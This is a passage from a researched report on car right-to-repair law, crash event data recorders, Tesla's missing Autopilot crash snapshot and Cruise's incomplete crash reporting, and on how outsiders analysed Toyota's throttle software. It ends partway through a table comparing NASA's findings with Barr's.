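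| Parts | Manufacturers may not require a particular brand of part or tool | Owners choose; manufacturers' safety and recall rules also apply to other makers' parts |
| Checks on quality | None comparable | Regular safety inspections, inspections after collision repairs, and disclosure of past repairs when a car is sold |

The REPAIR Act has more specific remedies for a blocked diagnosis. According to a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) committee memo, the FTC would enforce it, an advisory committee would review how it was working, and NHTSA would make rules on telling consumers about their rights. The SAFE Repair Act is mostly about bad repairs. Hilary Cain of the Alliance told Congress about a Texas workshop that had glued on a Honda's replacement roof when Honda's instructions called for welding. After a crash trapped and burned the couple inside, a jury held the workshop 75% liable,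 leaving it $31.5 million to pay. The workshop's manager testified that the insurer had steered it to the cheaper method. The case shows why repair methods matter, but it gives no reason to withhold instructions from other workshops, because this one failed by not following them.

Cain also argues that the REPAIR Act would release far more data than repairs need, and help parts makers copy designs that manufacturers had paid to develop. This is plausible for design data, and parts makers do have a commercial interest in the bill, but it isn't a reason to prevent a technician from clearing a fault code.

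Independent workshop owners disagree about whether they have the access they need. Shari Pheasant, who co-owns a 12-bay workshop in Nevada, told Fleet Maintenance that technicians there sometimes got "75 to 80%" of the way through a job before the scan tool required a dealer's code. The local dealerships were booked two months ahead. Jerry McNee, another owner, wrote to Congress that manufacturers do not lock independents out and that the repair bill would give a workshop like McNee's nothing new. McNee pays for all the tools and training that the manufacturers' standards require. Both owners may be right about their own businesses, since not every workshop can buy every tool. Ben Johnson of Repairify, which makes diagnostic tools, said a manufacturer's own tool costs up to $2,000 and that it was unrealistic to expect a workshop to buy 22 versions.

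### What the House committee approved

CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs* (2026) reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee set aside the full REPAIR Act on May 21, 2026 and adopted a narrower text. The text is part of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, H.R. 7389, which the committee approved 48 to 1. It would require manufacturers to comply with the main sections of the 2014 agreement and, for vehicles over 14,000 pounds, those of a similar 2015 agreement. The FTC would treat a breach like a breach of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Manufacturers could no longer avoid these obligations by withdrawing from the agreement.

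That would give the old promises a regulator for the first time. It would also fix them as they stood in 2014 and 2015, because later updates to the agreements would not be enforceable, which seems to include the 2023 renewal. Manufacturers would have no new duty to share data sent wirelessly. Instead, the FTC would study the subject and report within four years. The text has a good definition of a "technological barrier", which covers digital locks that a workshop cannot get opened at a fair and reasonable cost. But the definition only sets out what the FTC must describe in its report, and the text does not ban such barriers.

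The dealers' association, NADA, urges Congress to reject the REPAIR Act and pass the committee's version, which it considers balanced. Dealers would lose little under that version. Its effect on Massachusetts and Maine is less certain, because its repair provisions list several kinds of state law that they do not override, including laws on dealer franchises and privacy, but do not mention laws on access to repair data. Manufacturers might well argue in court that the provisions therefore override those laws.

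The repair text had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters planned to attach it to the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill. On November 6, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the bill and was unlikely to in the fewer than 20 working days left. An extension keeps existing transport programmes running until December 11 (Obando 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). If Congress extends them again without the repair text, the bill lapses in January. Rick Larsen, who is expected to lead the House transport committee from January, wants to start the next negotiations from the BUILD Act, so the repair provisions could return with it.

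### Deere: enforcement without a repair law

The FTC can act against some repair restrictions without any of these bills. In January 2025, the FTC and two states sued the tractor manufacturer Deere under general competition law. They alleged that Deere gave the full version of its diagnostic software only to its dealers and a weaker version to farmers, which let Deere and its dealers monopolise many repairs. Deere had already promised better access two years earlier in a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, much as car manufacturers had done in 2014.

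The parties settled in July 2026, about eighteen months after the lawsuit began, which was quick compared with the Massachusetts case. Stratmann (2026) writes in *Trump backs the freedom to fix. Now Congress must act* that the agreement forces Deere to give farmers and independent workshops the tools they need, and recommends it as a model for cars.

The FTC would find it harder to bring a similar case against car manufacturers. The allegation against Deere was simple because Deere offered one version of a product to dealers and a worse version to everyone else. Car manufacturers do sell repair information to independent workshops, so the FTC would have to show, company by company, that prices, delays or missing functions harmed competition. A settlement with one manufacturer would not bind the others. Competition law can probably deal with an outright refusal to sell better than with many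 manufacturers each charging for an expensive subscription.

### Europe makes access a condition of sale

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs official approval for each type of car before selling it. As one condition of approval, Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires manufacturers to give independent workshops diagnostic information, tools and software without restrictions or discrimination. They may charge only reasonable and proportionate fees. National authorities can investigate and fine manufacturers. The EPA has similar leverage over emissions, but the EU rule covers the whole car.

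FCA Italy, which makes Fiat cars, used a secure gateway that let outsiders read codes freely but restricted work such as clearing them or calibrating parts. For the restricted work, a technician had to register with FCA, log in, pay for a subscription and connect the tool to FCA's server. Two large repair companies in Germany, the workshop chain A.T.U and the windscreen repairer Carglass, sued in Cologne, and the court there asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the regulation allowed these conditions. In October 2023, in case C-296/22, the Court ruled that a manufacturer may not place conditions on access that the regulation does not contain, even to protect cars from hackers.

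American workshops face the same kind of gateway but have no comparable ruling to rely on. The Court's answer does not solve the security problem, though, because a thief with a laptop can also use an unrestricted port. The EU has a more promising arrangement for anti-theft functions. Accredited outside bodies that do not compete for repairs vet workshops and their employees, and those who pass get access to the protected information.

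The Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, addresses access to data sent over the radio link. The user of a car or other connected product can obtain the data it generates and have the manufacturer send them to a workshop of the user's choice. The user pays nothing, though the manufacturer may charge the workshop reasonable compensation. The right covers data the manufacturer can readily obtain, but not the conclusions it draws by analyzing them. In limited circumstances, the manufacturer can also refuse a request in order to protect safety or trade secrets.

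For a workshop, that might mean receiving a radar's trouble code before the car arrives. The Data Act doesn't oblige the manufacturer to explain the code or to let the workshop start the radar's self-test remotely. Regulation 2018/858 covers the explanation and the tools for a car in the workshop, but the manufacturer still largely controls remote commands. A dealer with access to those commands could therefore finish a diagnosis that an independent workshop could only start.

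### What workshops could do afterwards

The effect of the American measures is hard to isolate because the 2014 agreement spread the Massachusetts terms across the country within months, leaving no states for comparison. The tool market gives some indication. According to Fleet Maintenance, Noregon, which makes diagnostic tools for trucks, expects independent toolmakers to hold half of the diagnostic tool market by 2028, up from nothing in 1990. Truck dealers also use these tools, on brands other than their own. Noregon has reason to be optimistic because it sells such tools, but some of the means to diagnose are clearly now available outside the manufacturers.

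Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) surveyed independent workshops for *Closing Shop* and found that 88% of the mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software or could not afford it. About one repair in five needed a manufacturer's software, and mechanics estimated that buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting took a median of 1.25 hours each time. The three work for organisations that campaign for repair laws, and, as with the Auto Care Association's survey, the mechanics who chose to answer may not be typical. Their national total of 83 million lost hours a year, worth $12 billion, is even less reliable, because they multiplied the median by the number of repairs, which gives a correct total only if the median is close to the average.

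Even so, the delays they describe are mostly compatible with the 2014 agreement. A manufacturer that sells its software to everyone complies, even if a mechanic needs an hour to get it working. The laws and agreements focused on whether information was for sale and dealt much less with how many separate accounts, contracts and downloads a workshop would need.

Estimates of the cost to consumers need the same caution. Hanvey told Congress that repairs cost 36% more on average at dealers than at independents. Wiens and colleagues give the same figure for Massachusetts alone, from a 2020 study. If Hanvey's figure comes from that study, it is weak evidence about the whole country. In any case, the price difference doesn't show how much of it data restrictions cause.

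Workshops mostly had to bring complaints themselves, except where a regulator controlled approval of the car. In the gateway case, A.T.U and Carglass could afford to take a manufacturer to Europe's highest court, but a workshop with four employees could hardly do the same. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) argues more broadly that states pass repair laws for all kinds of products and then do not enforce them.

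Independent mechanics also meet new restrictions several years after manufacturers design them, because cars under warranty mostly go to dealers. Lisa Foshee, the Auto Care Association's general counsel, told Fleet Maintenance that cars with the newest restrictions were only now coming out of warranty. Foshee argued that because manufacturers plan so far ahead, workshops will not have the data in five years unless Congress requires it now. The FTC's study under the House bill could take four of those five years.

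## Who can read a car's data after a crash?

Almost every new car sold in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data in a crash. Police, insurers and independent engineers can buy the tools to read it. A car with driver assistance may also keep much larger logs of what its cameras and radar detected and what its software did in response. These logs are better evidence about the software, but investigators have often needed the manufacturer's help to obtain or decode them, and sometimes haven't known what to ask for.

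### What an event data recorder saves

The recorder normally sits in the module that controls the airbags. While the car is running, it keeps overwriting a few seconds of data in temporary memory, and it makes a lasting record only when there is an event. The US rule on these recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, defines an event as either a change in speed of at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds or the firing of a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag. A car that hits a pedestrian may not reach that change in speed, because a person is too light to slow the car much.

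*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) describes data that researchers recovered from the memory chip of a badly damaged airbag module. Five seconds before the collision, the car was travelling at 54 km/h with the engine at 1,600 revolutions a minute. The driver was pressing neither pedal and had the steering wheel turned 62 degrees to the left. In the last two seconds, the driver braked hard and made large steering movements, and the car had slowed to 19 km/h by the time the recorder triggered. The researchers' conclusion that the driver saw the collision coming is a fair inference, but the recorder had no data on what was in front of the car.

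### From five seconds to twenty

That record follows the standard NHTSA set in 2006, which requires five seconds of data before the crash at two samples a second. In December 2024, in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the agency raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The difference is large for a car travelling at 62 mph, or 27.7 metres a second:

| | 2006 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
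| Time recorded before the crash | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Samples per second | 2 | 10 |
| Distance travelled between samples | 13.9 m (45 ft) | 2.8 m (9 ft) |
| Distance travelled during the whole record | 139 m | 554 m |

A driver can press and release the wrong pedal within half a second, and the older recorder may miss it. Five seconds of data is also too short for many crashes at intersections, because the driver's critical mistake, such as rolling past a stop sign, may have happened earlier. NHTSA found that 20 seconds would capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection.

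Manufacturers do not have to meet the new standard yet. The original deadline was September 2027, but NHTSA postponed it in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, after petitions from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Fiat Chrysler and the engineering body SAE. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have another year.

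The petitioners argued on technical grounds that a crash can cut the car's power while the data are still in temporary memory. A longer record needs more permanent memory, and larger capacitors to keep the module running while it copies the data. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change required little new hardware. NHTSA had estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder, so the price of the parts was not much of an obstacle. The manufacturers' objection to redesigning models already in production was stronger.

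Manufacturers also had leverage, because Part 563 applies only to cars that have a recorder and doesn't require any car to have one. The Alliance warned that they might switch recorders off in models they could not redesign in time. NHTSA accepted that this could happen and gave it as a reason for the delay. By the estimate Advocates cited, more than 99% of vehicles already have a recorder, so the voluntary approach has worked well so far. But it leaves the regulator bargaining over what the recorder must save. The European Union, by contrast, requires recorders in new cars.

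### Who may read it, and with what

In early 2010, when Toyota was under investigation over unintended acceleration, the Associated Press reported that only one laptop in the United States could read the data recorders in the company's cars. Police officers or bereaved families who wanted the data had to ask Toyota, whose cars they suspected. Some competitors had already licensed their data formats to a toolmaker, so the restriction was not technically necessary.

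For cars built from September 2012, Part 563 requires a manufacturer that installs a recorder to make sure, by licensing or other means, that a tool to read it is on the market within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. This duty covers only the data that the rule requires, such as speed, braking, accelerator position, seat belt use and airbag timing. A manufacturer may store other data in a format that no commercial tool can read.

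Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Anyone else must have consent, a court order or grounds under one of a few other exceptions, which include traffic safety research that does not reveal whose car it was. An insurer therefore can't simply read the recorder without asking, and an owner who is suing the manufacturer doesn't need the manufacturer's permission. But the Act covers only data held in the recorder, so it does not determine who owns the logs that a car sends to its manufacturer's servers.

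Data from a car's recorder can correct a serious mistake about a crash. In April 2021, a Tesla hit a tree in Spring, Texas, and burned, killing two men. Local police said nobody had been in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, examined the steering wheel and the recorder's data. NTSB (2021) reported that the driver's and passenger's seats were both occupied when the car crashed.

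### Logs that only Tesla could decode

In May 2016 a Tesla drove under a lorry near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. No commercial tool could read the car's logs, so the NTSB relied on Tesla to convert them into usable measurements and had no independent way to check the conversion. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that the government define which data such systems must record and that the data be readily available to federal investigators.

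This dependence became awkward in 2018, after another fatal Autopilot crash, this one in Mountain View, California. Tesla published its own account during the investigation, and the NTSB removed the company from its formal role in the inquiry but still needed Tesla's data to explain the crash.

Dutch investigators had the same difficulty after a Model S crashed in 2016. Tesla said Autopilot had not been in use, and officials had to take the company's word for it, according to Jalopnik's *You Can Now Directly Read Data Logs From Tesla Vehicles*. Prosecutors could get data with a summons, but only the data they specified. "You can't request what you don't know," said Francis Hoogendijk of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, in NL Times' *Data collected by Tesla cars a goldmine for accident investigators* (2021).

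The institute therefore worked out how the logs were built, partly by studying Tesla's software in detail. In October 2021 it announced that it could read them without Tesla's help. Cyprus Mail (2021) reported that the logs showed how Autopilot was operating, along with speed, pedal positions, steering and braking, and that they could go back more than a year, depending on how the car was used. The institute tested the logs against its own Model S in 2019 and 2020 and found that the recorded speed was accurate to within about 1 km/h. It presented the work to other crash analysts, and Jalopnik reported that the institute released its tools to the public.

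Hoogendijk explained in ETSC's *Dutch data extraction breakthrough could lead to better road crash investigations* (2021) that the driver in a fatal Dutch crash thought Autopilot was steering but had switched on only the adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and not steering. The driver became distracted and the car drifted into the opposite lane. A standard recorder would have saved the speed and the steering angle, which would be consistent with almost any kind of inattention. The logs supported the more specific explanation that the driver had misunderstood which function was on.

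The Dutch work shows that a public laboratory can build this expertise, at least for one manufacturer's cars at one time. Doing so took years of specialist effort, and a manufacturer can change its data format or encryption with a software update. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) noted that most crash investigators in Europe had no routine access to such data.

### The missing snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

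At 9:14 pm on April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and looked away from the road to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at around 60 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was severely injured.

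According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), after a crash like this the car's computer gathers the relevant data into one file, called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla by radio. Tesla's system then unpacks the file, spreads the parts across its servers and indexes them by two numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an "augmented video" showing what the car's systems detected and commanded.

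McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car then "unlinked" its copy, which marked it for deletion. Teslas normally do both automatically. From then on, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could easily open.

The police did not know this. Corporal David Riso, who led the Florida Highway Patrol's investigation, testified that he asked one of Tesla's lawyers whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer told him to write a letter instead and told him what to put in it. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which quotes the trial transcript, reports that Riso received an owner's manual and data from the car's entertainment system, but not the snapshot.

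In June 2019 Riso took two computers from the wreck, one that ran the central screen and one that ran Autopilot, to a meeting the lawyer had arranged at a Tesla service centre. A technician connected the screen's computer to another Tesla, copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and told him that the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching that computer on could have started automatic updates, which might have overwritten the deleted snapshot.

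Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022. When their lawyers asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla found video from the forward camera and some logs but no snapshot. It had searched for both index numbers and found neither, so it concluded the car had never sent a snapshot. In 2024 it repeated to the court that it had nothing more to produce.

The plaintiffs could test that statement only because the Highway Patrol had kept the two computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. They were advised by a specialist, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart. According to him, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. He strongly objected. The two sides agreed on terms for extracting the data, and in October he searched a forensic copy of the computer's memory on his laptop. Within minutes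 he found the data marked for deletion and a record that Tesla had received the snapshot shortly after the crash.

He used the data to make the augmented video that Tesla had been unable to produce. The video shows that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, yet planned a path straight through the parked truck. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. A five-second EDR would have recorded three or four speed readings over the same stretch, but no data about the truck or the pedestrian.

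### Was it concealment?

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and asked Judge Beth Bloom either to rule against the company without a trial or to treat the defect in Autopilot as proven. Tesla admitted having the data from the start but said it had searched carefully and made an honest mistake. Its lawyer Joel Smith later called the company "clumsy" and told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because they showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

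In April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. She found a "negligent failure" by Tesla to locate and produce the data, but not enough evidence that the company had deliberately withheld it or tried to destroy it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering, evaluating and testing the data.

Electrek accuses Tesla of lying and of a deliberate cover-up, which goes well beyond what Judge Bloom found. But her ruling does not clear Tesla of every suspicion, because she was applying a very demanding standard of proof for the severe penalties the plaintiffs wanted. It remains unclear why Tesla still had the data when a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Deleting the index entries but not the underlying files would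 fit both facts, though Bloom did not find that this happened.

The police and the family could not search Tesla's servers, so when the company told them that no snapshot existed, they could not tell whether it had looked in the right place. An honest mistake would therefore have hindered them almost as much as a deliberately false answer. Tesla argued that it had no reason to attempt the "unconventional and untested methods" that the plaintiffs' consultant used. If that is true, an outsider had a diagnostic skill that the manufacturer had not thought to use, and expertise was less concentrated in the manufacturer than data was.

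Such access may not last. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Tighter security also protects drivers from thieves and hackers, so it isn't necessarily aimed at crash investigators, but it still affects them.

### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in July 2025. In August the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It awarded about $243 million in damages against Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks this down as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

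The missing data may have increased the award. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to discuss its handling of the data. Bloom ruled during the trial that this conduct could not justify punitive damages, because it happened after the crash and did not cause anyone's injuries, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press that the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Tesla has an interest in this argument because it would support a new trial, but it is quite believable that jurors punished what they took to be concealment.

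Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. With that cap, Tesla would owe roughly $170 million. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day, and the appeal was still pending in August.

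The threat of a verdict this large gives manufacturers a strong reason to search their servers properly, but litigation is a slow and uncertain remedy. The family waited more than five years for the snapshot, and they got it because the police had kept the hardware that held it and an outsider knew how to read it.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Tesla failed to find its own record, while Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had its record within hours but gave regulators an incomplete account of it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

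Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the employees had planned to show a video of the crash rather than describe it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and the employees did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

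Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. But Cruise later admitted, in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine.

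The engineering firm Exponent, also working for Cruise, then diagnosed the fault. The car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and, as programmed, made the car pull over. Outside engineers could evidently explain a driverless car's behaviour once they had the company's data. NHTSA and the Department of Motor Vehicles had engineers too, along with legal powers, but in the first days they depended on Cruise to tell them that the car had moved a second time. A standard EDR might not have helped, since hitting a pedestrian may not trigger one.

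### The duty to report crashes

Cruise owed NHTSA those reports under the Standing General Order, which the agency issued in June 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive without supervision, or driver assistance systems that both steer and control speed. A crash counts if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. This window includes crashes where the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, just before impact.

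NHTSA's order originally required a company to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and to send an update ten days later. In June 2025, the agency extended the deadline for serious crashes to five days and stopped requiring reports of driver assistance crashes whose only serious result was that a vehicle needed towing. It also set a minimum of $1,000 in property damage for reporting minor automated driving crashes. The longer deadline is a reasonable trade because it gives a company time to check its data and file one accurate report. Dropping the tow-only crashes loses more information, because a system can make a dangerous mistake in a crash that happens not to hurt anyone.

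In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with crash-reporting rules, because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. As with the missing snapshot, NHTSA first had to rely on the company's explanation of its own systems.

The public also sees less than NHTSA does. A company can ask the agency to keep parts of a report secret as confidential business information, and Tesla has used this to withhold the description of what happened and the software version involved. The Washington Post sued for such details. Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to compare how well different versions of its software and hardware performed. That is probably true, but drivers and researchers would want to make the same comparison,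 and without the version number they cannot tell whether an update made a system safer.

Even complete reports would be hard to compare. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars report crashes wirelessly learns about far more of them than one that waits for customers to complain. Tesla's high totals therefore partly reflect its good data collection. The reports also don't give the number of miles each system drove, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from them alone.

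### A recorder for the software

An investigator with a commercial tool can fairly easily use the standard recorder to find out, without the manufacturer's help, how fast the car was going, whether the driver braked and whether the seat belt was fastened. Manufacturers still hold most of the evidence about what the car's software detected, how it classified what it detected and why it did or did not warn the driver.

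When NHTSA was considering the delay to the 20-second rule, a group from the engineering association IEEE proposed a standard to start closing that gap. The standard was for a second recorder that would note whether a person or an automated system was driving, and would lock crash data with encrypted keys that the owner could use. NHTSA declined because the proposal was outside the scope of the rule. The agency is taking part in United Nations talks on automated driving that may produce a similar requirement, and it will have to consider adopting the result if the United States votes for it.

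Such a recorder would settle some disputes about who was driving, but the IEEE standard covers only systems that can drive without constant supervision, which McGee's Autopilot could not do. A record that Autopilot was on also would not have shown the jury that the car had detected a pedestrian 116 feet away and planned a path through the truck beside her. That evidence was in the snapshot, and no US rule requires a manufacturer to save one or to sell a tool that can read it.

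## Can regulators and outside researchers find vehicle faults without the manufacturer?

Regulators and outside researchers can often show, without the manufacturer's help, that a car is dangerous or breaks a rule. They may also be able to explain a mechanical fault, but to explain a software fault they have usually needed the manufacturer's code or an admission. Toyota's unintended acceleration, General Motors' ignition switch and Volkswagen's diesel engines show how much outsiders found out in three large American cases.

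### Why NHTSA called in NASA

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer controlled how far a motor opened the throttle. Between 2000 and 2010, NHTSA received 3,054 complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Many drivers said they had been pressing the brake.

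NHTSA had found two mechanical causes, floor mats that trapped the pedal and pedals that stuck, and Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles. The agency thought that most of the remaining drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Critics suspected the electronics, which NHTSA was poorly equipped to investigate. Its officials told House committee staff that it employed no electrical or software engineers. In February 2010, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood assured Congress that the agency had the necessary experts. WardsAuto's *DOT’s LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota* reported that he cited 125 engineers, some with electrical expertise, and 66 new posts to come. Both statements may have been true, since an engineer can know about electronics without having been hired to work on them, but neither shows that the agency could check an engine computer's code.

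A month later NHTSA asked NASA for help. David Strickland, who led NHTSA at the time, told E&E News that NASA handled massive amounts of software and had specialists in working out how systems fail, which was "the very capacity we needed".

### What NASA did

NASA had information and help that independent workshops and crash investigators usually lack. According to its *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), the team had unrestricted access to the throttle system's design, drawings and source code (the program as engineers wrote it). The software specialists worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010, at first in a Toyota building in Torrance, California, where they could question the company's engineers through an interpreter. Toyota also supplied a program for rough translation from Japanese.

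The team concentrated on the 2005 Camry, whose engine computer ran more than 280,000 lines of code. They used automated tools to search the code for common programming errors. Because Toyota had written its own coding rules, the standard tools didn't fit well, and people had to inspect some of the code by hand. The team used another tool to check whether programs running at the same time could interfere with each other. They also built mathematical models of the throttle software, ran them to look for dangerous behaviour, and compared the results with real cars.

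NHTSA supplied six Camrys bought from owners who had complained. The engineers exposed them to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, whereas typical certification tests use about 30. Some engines slowed or stalled, but the fields did not open a throttle.

NASA identified two ways the electronics could in theory open the throttle wide without storing a trouble code. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together looked like a driver pressing the accelerator. The engineers found one of these faults in a pedal from a complainant's car, where a tin whisker, a hair-like metal crystal, had connected the two sensor signals. But the second fault would have had to fall within a precise range and happen at the right moment. Toyota's warranty records did not show the large number of single faults that would be expected if pairs were causing crashes, since single faults should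 be far more common than matching pairs and most would store a trouble code.

The other possibility was a software malfunction in the main processor that a second, monitoring processor failed to detect. NASA found no path through the code that would cause such a malfunction. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Neither the car nor any diagnostic tool saved the state of the software before an incident, so such a fault might leave no evidence.

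NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reported that NASA had found no flaws in the code that would cause unintended acceleration, but left out NASA's qualification that this finding was limited to the tools it had used. NHTSA did have good evidence of its own for driver error. Its inspectors read the event data recorders of crashed cars, which then required Toyota's equipment. Except in one case, where a pedal was trapped, the drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had braked only in the last second or so, if at all.

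Outsiders had trouble checking NHTSA's and NASA's conclusions. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has long criticised NHTSA, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the two agencies had reached them. NHTSA published its report with redactions in February 2011 and released a version with some of the material restored in April.

### What the National Academies thought of NHTSA

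NHTSA also asked the National Academies to review how it dealt with car electronics in general. The National Research Council, their research arm, appointed 16 experts, who published *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* in 2012. They agreed with NHTSA's decision to close the Toyota investigation. Many drivers had reported that working brakes suddenly failed while the car was standing still or moving slowly. A throttle fault could not explain this, because the throttle system could not disable the brakes.

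The experts were nevertheless troubled that NHTSA could not convincingly answer questions about electronic safety and had needed so much help from NASA. Electronic throttles were simpler and more mature than the systems manufacturers were about to install. The experts also expected more faults that would leave no physical trace, and suggested studying a recorder that would continuously log the state of a car's electronics.

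They recommended that NHTSA set up a standing panel of outside experts rather than hire a large staff of software engineers, because they thought it unrealistic for the agency to employ specialists in every relevant field. They also declined to say how many engineers the agency needed until it had a long-term plan. That was reasonable, but a panel that meets occasionally can't read 280,000 lines of code, although it can help an agency decide when to bring in someone to do so.

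The report compares NHTSA with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews a manufacturer's safety work before anyone may build a new type of aircraft. The FAA has test pilots, inspectors and engineers in more than two dozen offices for this, but it still leaves many detailed checks to the manufacturers' own engineers. NHTSA sets performance standards and looks for defects after cars are on the road, so it usually has to start from complaints.

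### Eighteen months with Toyota's code

In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed driver error. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle software and pointed to 150 feet of skid marks. Koopman (2014), one of their software experts, took the marks as a sign that the throttle had been open while Bookout was braking.

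Their other software expert, Michael Barr, had been sceptical of NASA's report before lawyers suing Toyota hired him. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr writes that he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe about 18 months of access to the code in a secure room in Maryland, under confidentiality agreements.

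The Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks, and kept a list in memory of which ones were active. Barr argued that changing a single bit in this list could stop a task. One task, called Task X in court, calculated how far to open the throttle and ran all five safety modes that NASA had described. If Task X stopped, another task would keep the throttle where it was, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect. In one test, engineers stopped Task X while a car was set to cruise at 68 mph. The car sped up to more than 90 mph, and no safety function intervened for 30 seconds.

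Barr also told the jury that NASA had worked from incomplete or incorrect information:

| Subject | What NASA understood, according to Barr | What Barr's team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in the main processor | Hardware detected and corrected them | The memory had no such protection |
| Second copies of critical data | The software always kept them | Some data had none, including the throttle command |
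| Use of the stack, a limited area of working memory | 41% | 94%, or more in some conditions |
| Code of the monitoring processor | Toyota did not provide it | The team reviewed it and found that it could miss a stopped task |

NASA's report supports the first row, because it lists error correction among the memory's protections. Barr overstates the second row. NASA wrote that the software kept copies of only some data, but believed the throttle variables were among them.

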